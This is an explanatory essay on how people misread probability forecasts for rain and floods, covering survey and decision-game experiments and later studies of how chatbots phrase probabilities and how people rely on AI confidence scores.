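If there is a 60% chance of rain somewhere in the area, and the rain would reach half of it, the forecast is 30%. A reader who thinks 30% is the chance of rain somewhere in the area, when that chance is really 60%, might halve it again and conclude that the chance of rain at home is only 15%. A flood forecast can be ambiguous in the same way, because a river is more likely to flood some street in a town than a particular one.

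Gigerenzer and colleagues thought the definition of the event was only part of the problem, because people also have to supply the reference class themselves. In their example, a psychiatrist told patients that Prozac brought a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that 3 to 5 of every 10 patients would have one. Many patients thought they would have a problem in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist learned this only after switching to counts of patients and noticing that people seemed less anxious.

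Murphy treated a rain forecast as a statement about one particular day. On his account, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain would be equally happy with $3 for certain or $10 if it rains. Gigerenzer and colleagues replied that meteorologists still check such forecasts against many days, and that the public needs to know which days those are.

In the autumn of 2002, researchers asked 750 people in public places in five cities to imagine a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" and pick the best and worst of three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. The researchers counted the "days" reading as correct. It allows for a dry day, whereas under the other two readings rain is certain and only its duration or location is unknown.

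About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose "days". In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only between a fifth and a third did, and "time" was the most common choice. People in the European cities also named "days" most often as the worst of the three answers, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". When respondents answered in their own words, several in New York and Berlin said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

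Yet few people got the number itself wrong. Most could restate 30% as 3 in 10, or as odds of 7 to 3 against rain, and only a few wrongly converted it to odds of 3 to 10, which is a 23% chance. This supports Murphy's diagnosis, though not very strongly, because someone can rewrite 30% as 3 in 10 without knowing what either figure refers to.

Years of seeing such forecasts had not taught people much either. New Yorkers had the longest experience and did best, but results in the other four cities did not follow the order in which forecasters had introduced percentages. Across individuals, the share of a person's life spent with these forecasts had a correlation of 0.2 with choosing "days", so it accounted for about 4% of the variation. Publishers are partly to blame. The *Berliner Morgenpost* printed the chance of rain on a dial every day and never explained it. The Dutch weather institute did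 explain its forecasts, but its table described a chance of 30–70% both as "possible" and as rain "in some places", which invites the "region" reading.

### Telling people what the number refers to

Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed a 50-word forecast as a remedy. It would give the 30% chance of rain, add that the figure does not indicate how long, where or how much it will rain, and explain that at least some rain follows on 3 out of 10 occasions when meteorologists make this prediction. That explanation describes calibration, so it would also work for forecasts about elections and treaties. But the survey did not test whether the longer forecast helped.

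In 2009, Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues tested how students understood rain forecasts. More than 450 students took part in three experiments, according to the university. In the first, students saw a low or high chance of rain with one of several icons, and said how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the region. The correct answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", and 43% gave that answer to both. In the second, students explained the forecast in their own words. Few said what the percentage meant, and about as many were right as in the first experiment.

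The third experiment compared the usual forecast with one that also gave the chance of no rain, and with one that added a pie chart. This time 52% of the students answered correctly, and those who saw the chance of no rain were significantly less likely to make a mistake. Joslyn suspects that some people settle on a single outcome because it is hard to keep several in mind. A reminder that it may stay dry makes it harder to settle on just one.

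Still, about half of these students were wrong even in the most successful experiment. Juanchich and Sirota reviewed attempts to explain what a chance of rain refers to and found that the explanations helped only slightly, if at all. So the researchers had good evidence that readers were unsure which event the forecast described, but much weaker evidence that an explanation would fix this.

### An awkwardly worded right answer

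Juanchich and Sirota suggested that the tests were partly at fault. "It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow" is an odd sentence, and people may have rejected it for that reason even though they understood the forecast well enough. They asked 92 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to rate five readings of a 30% chance of rain. Participants rated the "days" reading lowest for clarity, usefulness and correctness. About a third called it absolutely incomprehensible, and 44% said it was not at all easy to imagine.

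The researchers then wrote a new correct answer based on how forecasters produce the number. Forecasters run a computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions and call the set of runs an ensemble. The chance of rain is mainly the share of runs in which it rains, so if 15 runs out of 50 produce rain, the chance is 30%. In the new answer, rain would fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts".

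Of 114 new participants, 59% chose the correct answer, 20% chose "region", 10% chose "time", and the rest wrote their own answer. Among those who picked a listed answer, 67% were right, compared with 53% in an earlier study that used the "days" wording with the same kind of participants. Juanchich and Sirota conclude that earlier studies were too pessimistic.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In a pilot study, 121 people matched each reading to what it was a percentage of. For the new wording, 60% picked simulations but 29% picked forecasters, perhaps because "30% of the ensemble of forecasts" sounds like 30% of the people who make them. The main study did not list the "forecasters" reading as an option, so anyone who held it could easily have chosen the new answer and been counted as correct. The participants were also better educated than Americans overall, and the researchers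 dropped one of their three questions because its answers were unrelated to answers to the other two.

Their second question, about what was certain for tomorrow, is more informative because it avoids all these phrases. In response, 73% of participants recognised that it might not rain at all, while 24.5% thought that rain was certain and only its place or duration was in doubt. Someone who thinks the forecast means that 30% of meteorologists expect rain has the wrong reference class, but still knows that the day may be dry, which is most of what they need to know to decide whether to take an umbrella.

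In *That's not what my app says*, Vaughn, Sherman-Morris and colleagues (2024) asked 600 Americans online, 563 of whom used a weather app, what they would expect from a 30% and a 70% chance of rain. They scored 94.8% as interpreting the 30% forecast correctly and 66.4% as interpreting the 70% forecast correctly. The answers they counted as correct were that "some locations" in the area would get rain at 30% and "most locations" would at 70%. This is close to the "region" reading, which Gigerenzer and colleagues counted as a mistake, so the survey doesn't settle whether the public understands these forecasts.

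The area reading is sometimes right. If forecasters are certain that scattered showers will reach 30% of an area, the chance of rain at any one point is 30%, and "some locations will get rain" is correct. On other days, the same 30% may mean that the whole area will probably stay dry. The survey can't show how many app users knew this. It found that between 22% and 27% of them also took the 30% as a sign of how much, how long or how hard it would rain, while fewer than 7% did so for the 70%. Apparently, more people take a low chance to mean light or brief rain than take a high chance to mean a downpour.

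The results of all these studies depend heavily on which answer the researchers accepted:

| Study | Who answered | Answer counted as correct | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, 1980 | 79 residents of Eugene | 30% chance at any one point | 39% |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | 103 people in New York | Rain on 30% of days like tomorrow | About two-thirds |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | 647 people in four European cities | Rain on 30% of days like tomorrow | A fifth to a third |
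| Joslyn and colleagues, 2009 | Over 450 students in three experiments | The forecast doesn't tell how long or where | 43% and 52% |
| Juanchich and Sirota | 114 people online | Rain in 30% of an ensemble | 59% |
| Juanchich and Sirota | The same 114 people | Rain is not certain | 73% |
| Vaughn and colleagues | App users, 30% forecast | Some locations will get rain | 95% |
| Vaughn and colleagues | App users, 70% forecast | Most locations will get rain | 66% |

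The same people can answer differently when a question is worded differently. Juanchich and Sirota describe a 2008 national American survey by Morss and colleagues that asked about one 60% forecast in two ways. While 29% answered one question correctly and 19% the other, only 7% got both right. If the two answers were unrelated, about 5.5% would have got both right by chance, so the questions can hardly have measured a stable understanding. Professionals don't agree on the answer either. In an Australian study, 79% of the public chose the reading the researchers considered correct, but only 55% of weather forecasters did.

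No single figure for how many people "understand" a chance of rain is therefore very reliable. The studies do support the conclusion that most people can restate the number and that, at least among fairly well-educated Americans, most know that a 30% chance allows for a dry day, though a substantial minority don't.

### When a misreading changes a decision

The misreadings seem to matter little for small decisions. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among people who held the "days" reading, 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". Some difference is expected, because people who think rain is certain have more reason to prepare, but few forecasts fall between 51% and 56%. Joslyn's students who misread the forecast were also more likely to say they would carry an umbrella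 or wear a hood.

Misreading a forecast does more harm when the precautions are more burdensome. Juanchich and Sirota imagine a farmer who takes a 20% chance of rain to mean that it will certainly rain for a fifth of the day, postpones the harvest and loses part of the crop. Likewise, a resident who takes "a 20% chance of flooding" to mean that a fifth of the town will definitely flood might leave home, even though leaving is only worthwhile when the chance of flooding is well above 20%.

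But the best way to test whether probabilities help people decide is to give them to some people and not others, then compare their decisions. This comparison doesn't require settling which reading of a probability is correct.

### Salting the roads

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) takes this approach. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a doctoral dissertation that Joslyn supervised, describes one experiment in full. In a computer game, 304 students each ran a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter days, a student saw a forecast of the overnight low and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in game money. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, which brought a $6,000 penalty.

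If the chance of freezing is p, the expected cost of not salting is $6,000 × p. Salting is the better bet when

$6,000 × p > $1,000, that is, when p > 1/6, or about 17%

A 20% chance of freezing was therefore enough to justify salting, even though the roads would stay clear on four out of five such nights. Nobody told the students the threshold for salting, so they had to work it out or guess.

One group saw only the expected temperature. A second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a number of days out of 100. The fourth group saw the temperature and advice from a "decision support aid", which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. The forecasts were fairly accurate for half of the game, with an average error of 3.3°F, and the average error was twice as large for the other half.

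LeClerc compared the expected cost of each decision with that of the best possible decision, so luck with the weather did not affect the score. The table shows each group's average shortfall per night and how often it made each kind of mistake.

| What students saw with the temperature | Shortfall, accurate forecasts | Shortfall, less accurate forecasts | Failed to salt when they should have | Salted when they shouldn't have |
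|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | $140 | $521 | 51% | 30% |
| Advice | $127 | $459 | 51% | 22% |
| Chance of freezing | $91 | $355 | 65% | 10% |
| Number of days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 54% | 21% |

Students who saw a chance of freezing, in either form, made significantly better decisions than students who saw the temperature alone. With the percentage, the average shortfall over the two halves was about a third smaller. Their decisions also worsened less when the forecasts became less accurate. The advice did not significantly improve decisions compared with the temperature alone, even though always following it would have produced perfect results. Recommendations from an AI advisor might also fail to improve decisions if they leave out the probability behind them.

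Students who saw the percentage did better overall, even though they left the roads unsalted on 65% of the nights when they should have salted them, more than any other group. Presumably they did better because they tended to salt on the nights when freezing was most likely. On average, not salting costs only $200 more than salting when the chance of freezing is 20%, but $1,700 more when it is 45%. The percentage seems to have helped students tell dangerous nights from safer ones, but they acted as if the threshold for salting were far above 17%.

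A student who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have beaten every group in the table. This strategy would have fallen short by only $76 a night when the forecasts were accurate, and by nothing when they were less accurate, because the chance of freezing on those nights was never below 26%. The way LeClerc paid the students may explain why so few used it. They received $1 in cash for every $1,000 above $24,000 that they had left at the end, and salting every night left exactly $24,000. A student who did so therefore earned nothing, the same as one who lost everything. The payment may not be the whole explanation, because psychologists have also found that people facing a certain loss often prefer to gamble on a larger one.

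The benefit also depended on seeing the accurate forecasts first. All the results in the table come from the 150 students who did. Among the other 134, who began with the less accurate forecasts, the probability made no significant difference in either half of the game.

### Other games with money at stake

Adding a probability helped less in the original salting game, which Roulston and colleagues ran at Penn State University in 2006. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the Met Office, the United Kingdom's weather service, reports that students who saw the uncertainty in each night's temperature made more money, and more steadily, than students who knew only the average error. A third group also saw the chance of freezing and did no better than those who saw the uncertainty alone. Few students came close to the best possible result, and Mylne concludes that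 they would have needed further guidance to get the full benefit.

The gains were clearer when the task was to choose the likelier of two events. Roulston and Kaplan offered 153 students in Britain 50 pence if the event they picked came true, for instance that Monday would be colder than 7°C at midday or that Wednesday would be colder than 6°C. Students who saw only a single temperature for each day picked the likelier event 68.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those who also saw a range. Most of the difference came from questions in which the range changed the answer. In a later experiment of the same kind, students who had the range did very slightly worse on questions where it was not needed.

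To test people other than students, the Met Office helped create an online game in which more than 8,000 players ran an ice-cream business and decided when and where to sell. Players who saw the chance of rain scored better on average than those who didn't, and the extra information did not confuse them when the decision was easy. Players who saw only a rain symbol considerably overestimated how likely rain was. This is a reason to include probabilities in forecasts, because readers who aren't given one make up their own, which may be inaccurate. People who choose to play an online weather game are probably more interested in forecasts than most, but *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) also reports that the benefits of numerical chances don't depend on higher education.

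Participants in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, who saw a picture of the uncertainty in a temperature forecast, also took more risk than they should have. Their decisions came closer to the best ones when they also learned how confident the forecaster was, but they had already practised the task by then.

These experiments consistently found that, on average, people make better decisions with some information about uncertainty than with none. The results are much less consistent on whether that information has to be a probability, and even the successful groups fell well short of the best possible decisions.

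### What the reviews conclude

Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2022) collected 327 studies for *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a "living systematic review" that they plan to keep adding to. They conclude that the research "strongly suggests" that average people can make sense of probability information if forecasters consider how to present it, and that this information generally improves decisions when presented appropriately.

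Mylne draws heavily on their work and adds the Met Office's own experiments. Like them, he finds that people understand probabilities and decide better with them "provided that the information is presented appropriately". In the final pages of his report, he drops this condition and concludes that "on average people do understand probabilistic forecasts". A two-part article in the journal *Weather* followed in 2026. The first part, *Probability forecasts* (Mylne, 2026), explains how ensembles work and leaves the question of whether people will understand them to the second. The Met Office announced the articles in *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, where Mylne says of the idea that probabilities are too hard for the public, "this assumption is wrong".

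The Met Office has an interest in this conclusion because it plans to rely entirely on ensembles, which naturally produce probabilities. That is no reason to dismiss the review, but the evidence is less uniform than its summary suggests. According to Mylne, nearly all the relevant studies in the larger review found better decisions, more trust "and/or" more understanding. A study could count in favour of probabilities by showing any one of these, including more trust without better understanding. Mylne's claim also rests on 15 of the 327 studies, as many of the others compare ways of presenting a probability. Mylne reports that the "vast majority" of people chose correctly in Juanchich and Sirota's study, but the figure was 59%, or 67% without those who wrote their own answer.

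### What "presented appropriately" excludes

Many of the forecasts the public sees don't meet this condition. Both reviews recommend that forecasters say clearly what event a probability refers to and put a number next to any word such as "unlikely". They also discuss counts of cases and rows of icons as alternatives to percentages. A bare "30%" beside a cloud on a phone doesn't make the event clear, and neither does "a 20% chance of flooding" with no place, time or depth of water.

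Mylne suggests making the event itself narrower instead of attaching Gigerenzer's 50 words to every forecast. A forecast for one town leaves less room for the "region" reading, and an hourly forecast leaves less room for the "time" reading. But narrower forecasts can hide a risk that matters. A thunderstorm may be very unlikely to hit any one place in any one hour, but quite likely to hit somewhere within 10 km during the afternoon. A mayor preparing the whole town needs the probability for the wider area and the whole afternoon, while a resident looking at an hourly forecast for one street may see only small numbers.

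The claim that people can use probabilities when they are presented appropriately could become impossible to refute, because any misreading can be blamed on the presentation afterwards. The claim is testable only if forecasters specify the right presentation in advance and then try it on new people, as Joslyn did with the chance of no rain. Students did better with that presentation, but many still gave the wrong answer.

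Defining the event wouldn't have prevented most of the errors in the election experiment by Westwood and colleagues. Most people in it seem to have recognised the number as a chance of winning but inferred too large a margin from it. People make a similar mistake with rain forecasts when they take a low chance of rain to mean light rain. In both cases they know what the number is a chance of, but use it to answer a different question, such as how much rain will fall or how large the winning margin will be.

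### From a game to a real warning

Some of the evidence in the reviews concerns what people say they would do, which may be a poor guide to what they do, as with intentions to vote. Ripberger and colleagues include studies of intentions along with studies of decisions and behaviour, and several findings on forecast graphics concern whether people intend to protect themselves.

The salting game is better evidence because students' choices had consequences, but only a few dollars were at stake. Unlike most people making real decisions, the students knew exactly what salting and freezing would cost, made 120 similar decisions, and saw each result straight away. A family in a flood zone may face a similar decision once in ten years, with only a vague idea of what the water would destroy. LeClerc acknowledges that the task is much simpler than real road maintenance, in which managers consider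 more than the overnight low.

People often ignore real warnings, even definite ones. LeClerc cites Hurricane Ike in 2008, when 40% of residents on the Gulf Coast stayed despite orders to evacuate and a warning of "certain death". When Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, only 33% of the people later interviewed in the city's lowest-lying zone had left. These cases show that people may not follow even plain instructions, as happened with the advice in the salting game. They don't show that probabilities fail, because officials usually issue such orders without giving the probability behind them.

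A stated probability might persuade some of these people, because it lets them weigh the danger against their own circumstances. It might also falsely reassure them. If moving a family's belongings upstairs costs $500 in time and effort and a flood would destroy $25,000 worth of them, moving them is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 2%, but a forecast of 5% may look too low to bother about. LeClerc reports that in an earlier salting experiment by Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn, students who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions overall, but the number did not help them on nights when the chance was low and salting was still the right choice.

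## Misreadings that AI advisors add

A resident who asks a chatbot whether the river will flood on Thursday usually gets a few paragraphs, which may call a flood "unlikely" and explain why without giving a percentage. Some researchers argue that such answers mislead people even when the underlying forecast is sound. Language models may use probability words differently from their readers, a long explanation may make an answer seem more reliable than it is, and a model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right.

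Better forecasts would not remove these problems. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models predict the results of economics experiments published after the models' training data ended, and concluded that such forecasts could be useful for policy. An official who used one would still have to understand what it meant.

### What a chatbot means by "likely"

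Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California (USC) and two colleagues compared how people and language models interpret 17 common phrases, such as "probable", "we doubt" and "little chance". They asked several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE-4.0, to put a percentage on each phrase in dozens of scenarios, and published the results in *npj Complexity*. According to Ballon's USC news article, *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, the models differed significantly from people on 13 of the 17 phrases. People took "likely" to mean a chance of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths. The two agreed closely on extreme phrases such as "almost certain". In several cases, GPT-3.5 matched people better than the more advanced GPT-4 did.

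*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while the reader assumes about 65%. The reader is then less sure than the forecast warrants, which is the opposite of the usual worry about AI. The same mismatch does more harm with words for small chances. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher chance than the reader assumes, the reader will underestimate the danger.

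A later study, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), tested more models, including newer ones, and found a smaller gap. The 19 models ranged from small ones that can run on a laptop to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model converted 11 expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times over, and the study compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and their numbers agreed with people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

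For the other words, the models gave higher numbers than people did, whether the word described a likely or an unlikely event. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, so the models' numbers for these two words are about 5 points higher on average. The difference is about 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and between 1 and 2 for "very likely" and "very unlikely". Petridis and colleagues suspect that the gap is wider for negative words, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

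A gap of 5 percentage points makes no difference to most decisions, but it can matter near a decision threshold. In the salting game, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 17%. Suppose a chatbot calls a 20% chance of freezing "unlikely", and a road manager takes the word to mean 15%. The manager would leave the roads unsalted, even though a 20% chance was high enough to justify salting them.

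These comparisons test how models interpret a word, but a forecasting chatbot has to choose one. Petridis and colleagues therefore also gave models a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four of the smaller models were off by more than 26 points, worse than the 25 points a model would average by answering "50" every time. The large models therefore seem to use these words much as they interpret them, so the differences between how models and people interpret the words probably affect these models' forecasts too. With the smallest models, readers can infer little from a word about any number behind it.

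Part of the problem would exist with a human forecaster, because people also disagree about what "likely" means. The AI adds a fairly consistent shift in one direction, and its other beliefs may also affect the number. In earlier work that Petridis and colleagues describe, models gave the same word a higher percentage when it was attached to a statement they treated as true, and this effect was much stronger in models than in people.

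Chatbots also rewrite other people's forecasts. Ballon imagines a doctor who writes in her notes that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", meaning 1 or 2%, and asks an AI to turn the notes into an email to a patient. The AI changes this to "a meaningful risk", and the patient considers skipping the vaccine. A council that used a chatbot to simplify a flood bulletin could change the apparent risk in the same way.

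### Longer answers and more confident readers

People who understand the words still have to judge how far to believe the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well they do this. Each of 301 Americans recruited online saw 40 questions with a language model's answers. The questions were either multiple-choice on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, or trivia, answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was correct.

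When a language model picks an answer, it assigns a probability to each option. Users normally can't see these probabilities, but researchers can read them directly, and they were a fairly good guide to which answers were right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability would be higher for the right one about 75% of the time on the multiple-choice questions and 78% on the trivia. Participants who had read the model's ordinary explanations managed only 59% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%, so the explanations barely conveyed the useful information about reliability that the probabilities contained.

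On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were right more often than they were. Participants' confidence in the answers matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own probabilities did, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. The choice of questions may have widened the gap. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' probabilities were low, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have overrated it. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

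Other participants saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and stated confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and the shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. The extra text did not help them spot mistakes. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, which is no real difference.

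*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a smaller experiment. 27 people worked on visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation of that answer, and could revise their own answer after each. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation didn't improve accuracy further (49%), but it made people more confident.

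A human expert's long explanation might have the same effect, but an expert has to spend time writing one and may struggle to write a good one for a guess. A chatbot can produce several fluent paragraphs for any answer, so readers can infer very little from their length.

People did respond sensibly to the wording. They gave an answer the lowest chance of being right when its explanation began with "I am not sure", a higher chance when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and the highest when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording followed its internal probability, by keeping only the responses in which the two matched. Participants' confidence followed the model's accuracy much more closely in these cases.

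Yet this did not improve participants' own answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if a person has nothing better to replace it with. A resident who doubts a chatbot's flood forecast, by contrast, can check the weather service's forecast.

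### Stated confidence and reliance

A chatbot may also give a confidence score, its stated probability that its answer is right. For a yes-or-no event, this score is a probability forecast, so "There will be no flood, and I am 80% sure" means the same as "a 20% chance of a flood". Experiments on confidence scores are therefore the closest of these studies to the resident's problem. However, if a score is badly calibrated, the forecast itself is inaccurate, not just badly expressed.

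Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low. Their 126 participants chose which of three places each of a series of city photographs showed. An AI then suggested an answer and gave its confidence as a percentage, and participants could change their answers. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

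| AI's average stated confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in the AI's confidence scores, in either direction, removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. People who saw inflated scores accepted more wrong advice, and people who saw scores that were too low rejected more good advice. When asked whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high, 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people thought the scores were about right, and all three groups trusted the AI about equally.

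Participants had little chance to do better because nobody told them which answers were correct. In a second experiment with 126 new people, the researchers gave feedback after each practice photograph and told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. About three-quarters recognised that its confidence scores were inaccurate. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and began to reject good advice. Overall, they did not gain significantly more from the AI than people who did not know the scores were inaccurate. Residents warned that an advisor exaggerates could similarly ignore it instead of adjusting its numbers.

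Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found an even larger difference in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026. In their experiment, 184 people each solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on exactly half of the puzzles. When right answers were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low confidence, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points when the labels were reversed.

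Misleading labels did the most harm when they showed low confidence. People who had first answered wrongly often kept their answer when the AI gave the right one with low confidence. The study's odds-based measure of this mistake was almost 12 times as high for misleading labels as for fitting ones, and its measure of following wrong advice was about three times as high.

Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated", but not in the usual sense. A well-calibrated advisor that gives 80% to each of its answers will be wrong on one in five of them, and they would count each of those mistakes as miscalibrated. The 20-point gain therefore measures the benefit of an advisor that expressed doubt exactly when it was wrong, which no real forecaster can achieve. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

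Participants rated the advice with fitting labels as slightly more useful, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale, and the researchers suggest that they may have sensed which labels were misleading. This is weak evidence, since the ratings depended much more on how confident the AI sounded. When Li and colleagues asked people directly, most had not noticed.

Exaggerated confidence might sometimes help. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This makes sense if people give too little weight to good advice. But a public body that inflated its forecasts for this reason would knowingly publish wrong numbers, and anyone who took them at face value would make worse decisions.

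### Showing the probability

One remedy is to show people the model's own probability. When the chatbot writes "80%", nobody has to guess what "likely" means. It is less clear whether this also helps people judge when to rely on the AI.

After the small experiment with explanations, Cohen and colleagues ran two larger experiments to compare different kinds of support. In one, 100 people solved visual puzzles, 20 of them without help and 80 with an AI's answer. Some of the 80 saw only the answer, while others also saw a written explanation, a picture highlighting the parts of the puzzle that influenced the AI, or the AI's probability for each possible answer. In the other, 80 people answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time in both experiments.

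| Task and support | AI's right answers that people accepted | AI's wrong answers that people corrected | Questions people got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many AI mistakes as people who saw explanations. This is weak evidence for the remedy, because the differences between the kinds of support were not statistically significant, either in mistakes corrected (p = 0.055) or in overall accuracy. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference or produced this one by chance. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so the two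 groups faced different mistakes.

The LSAT questions gave the opposite result. People who saw explanations got 72.5% right, significantly more than those who saw probabilities (47.0%) or the answer alone (48.5%). Only the group that saw explanations beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, so the other groups would have scored higher by copying its answers.

The likely reason is that readers can check an explanation of a written argument against the argument itself. An attentive person may notice a gap in the AI's explanation of an LSAT answer, but a description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the pattern. Residents can check part of an explanation of a flood forecast, such as whether the chatbot used today's gauge reading, but they can't easily check whether that reading justifies 20% rather than 40%.

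People may also fail to make full use of a probability. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had replaced the participant's whenever the AI's top probability was well ahead of the next one. They devised this rule after the experiment, so the figure may be too optimistic, but the result resembles that of the salting game, where students given a probability also did much worse than a simple rule would have.

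### How far people move towards an AI's advice

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how people change their minds when an AI gives no probability. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives.) They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI had calculated its own probability for every face, but it told participants only "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", depending on which side of 50% that probability fell. Participants could then revise their estimates.

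On average, people moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's advice, but how far they moved depended on where they started. People who initially put the chance at 10% or less (2.5% on average) moved to about 32% when the AI said "over 21". People who started between 40% and 50% moved by only about 8 points.

Probability theory recommends nearly the reverse. The AI said "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not. If a participant's first estimate was well calibrated, and the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the participant's, then

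new odds = old odds × 0.83 / 0.30

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. By this formula, someone who starts at 2.5% should rise to about 7%, while someone who starts at 45% should rise to about 69%.

People who were almost certain had good reason to make large jumps when the AI disagreed. Participants' first estimates fell on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, so even people who were almost certain were often wrong. The small moves by people who were unsure are harder to explain. Perhaps they thought the same faces would fool both them and the AI, which would make its opinion less informative. Whatever the reason, moving so little hurt their accuracy. Their final estimates were on the correct side 66% of the time, while the AI was right 76% of the time.

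Half of the participants had learned the AI's accuracy, both overall (about 76%) and for each kind of face. This hardly changed how they updated. At the end, they estimated its overall accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who had received no information. If these results carry over to public forecasts, publishing an AI advisor's track record may have little effect on how people use it.

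General warnings don't solve the problem either. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a more detailed account of the risks of asking chatbots about health (*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*). The detailed account reduced trust in chatbots but did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on them. In the second experiment by Li and colleagues, too, lowering people's trust was easier than helping them decide when to trust the AI.

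### Distrust of the AI label

People can also trust AI too little. Participants in Kovach and colleagues' study underestimated the AI's accuracy, and other studies have found that people give a forecast less weight when they know an AI made it.

The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* describes a survey of more than 6,000 adults. According to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*, 11% were "very confident" in machine-learning forecasts and 30% in traditional ones. Many respondents had probably never knowingly used an AI weather forecast, so their answers reflect expectations more than experience.

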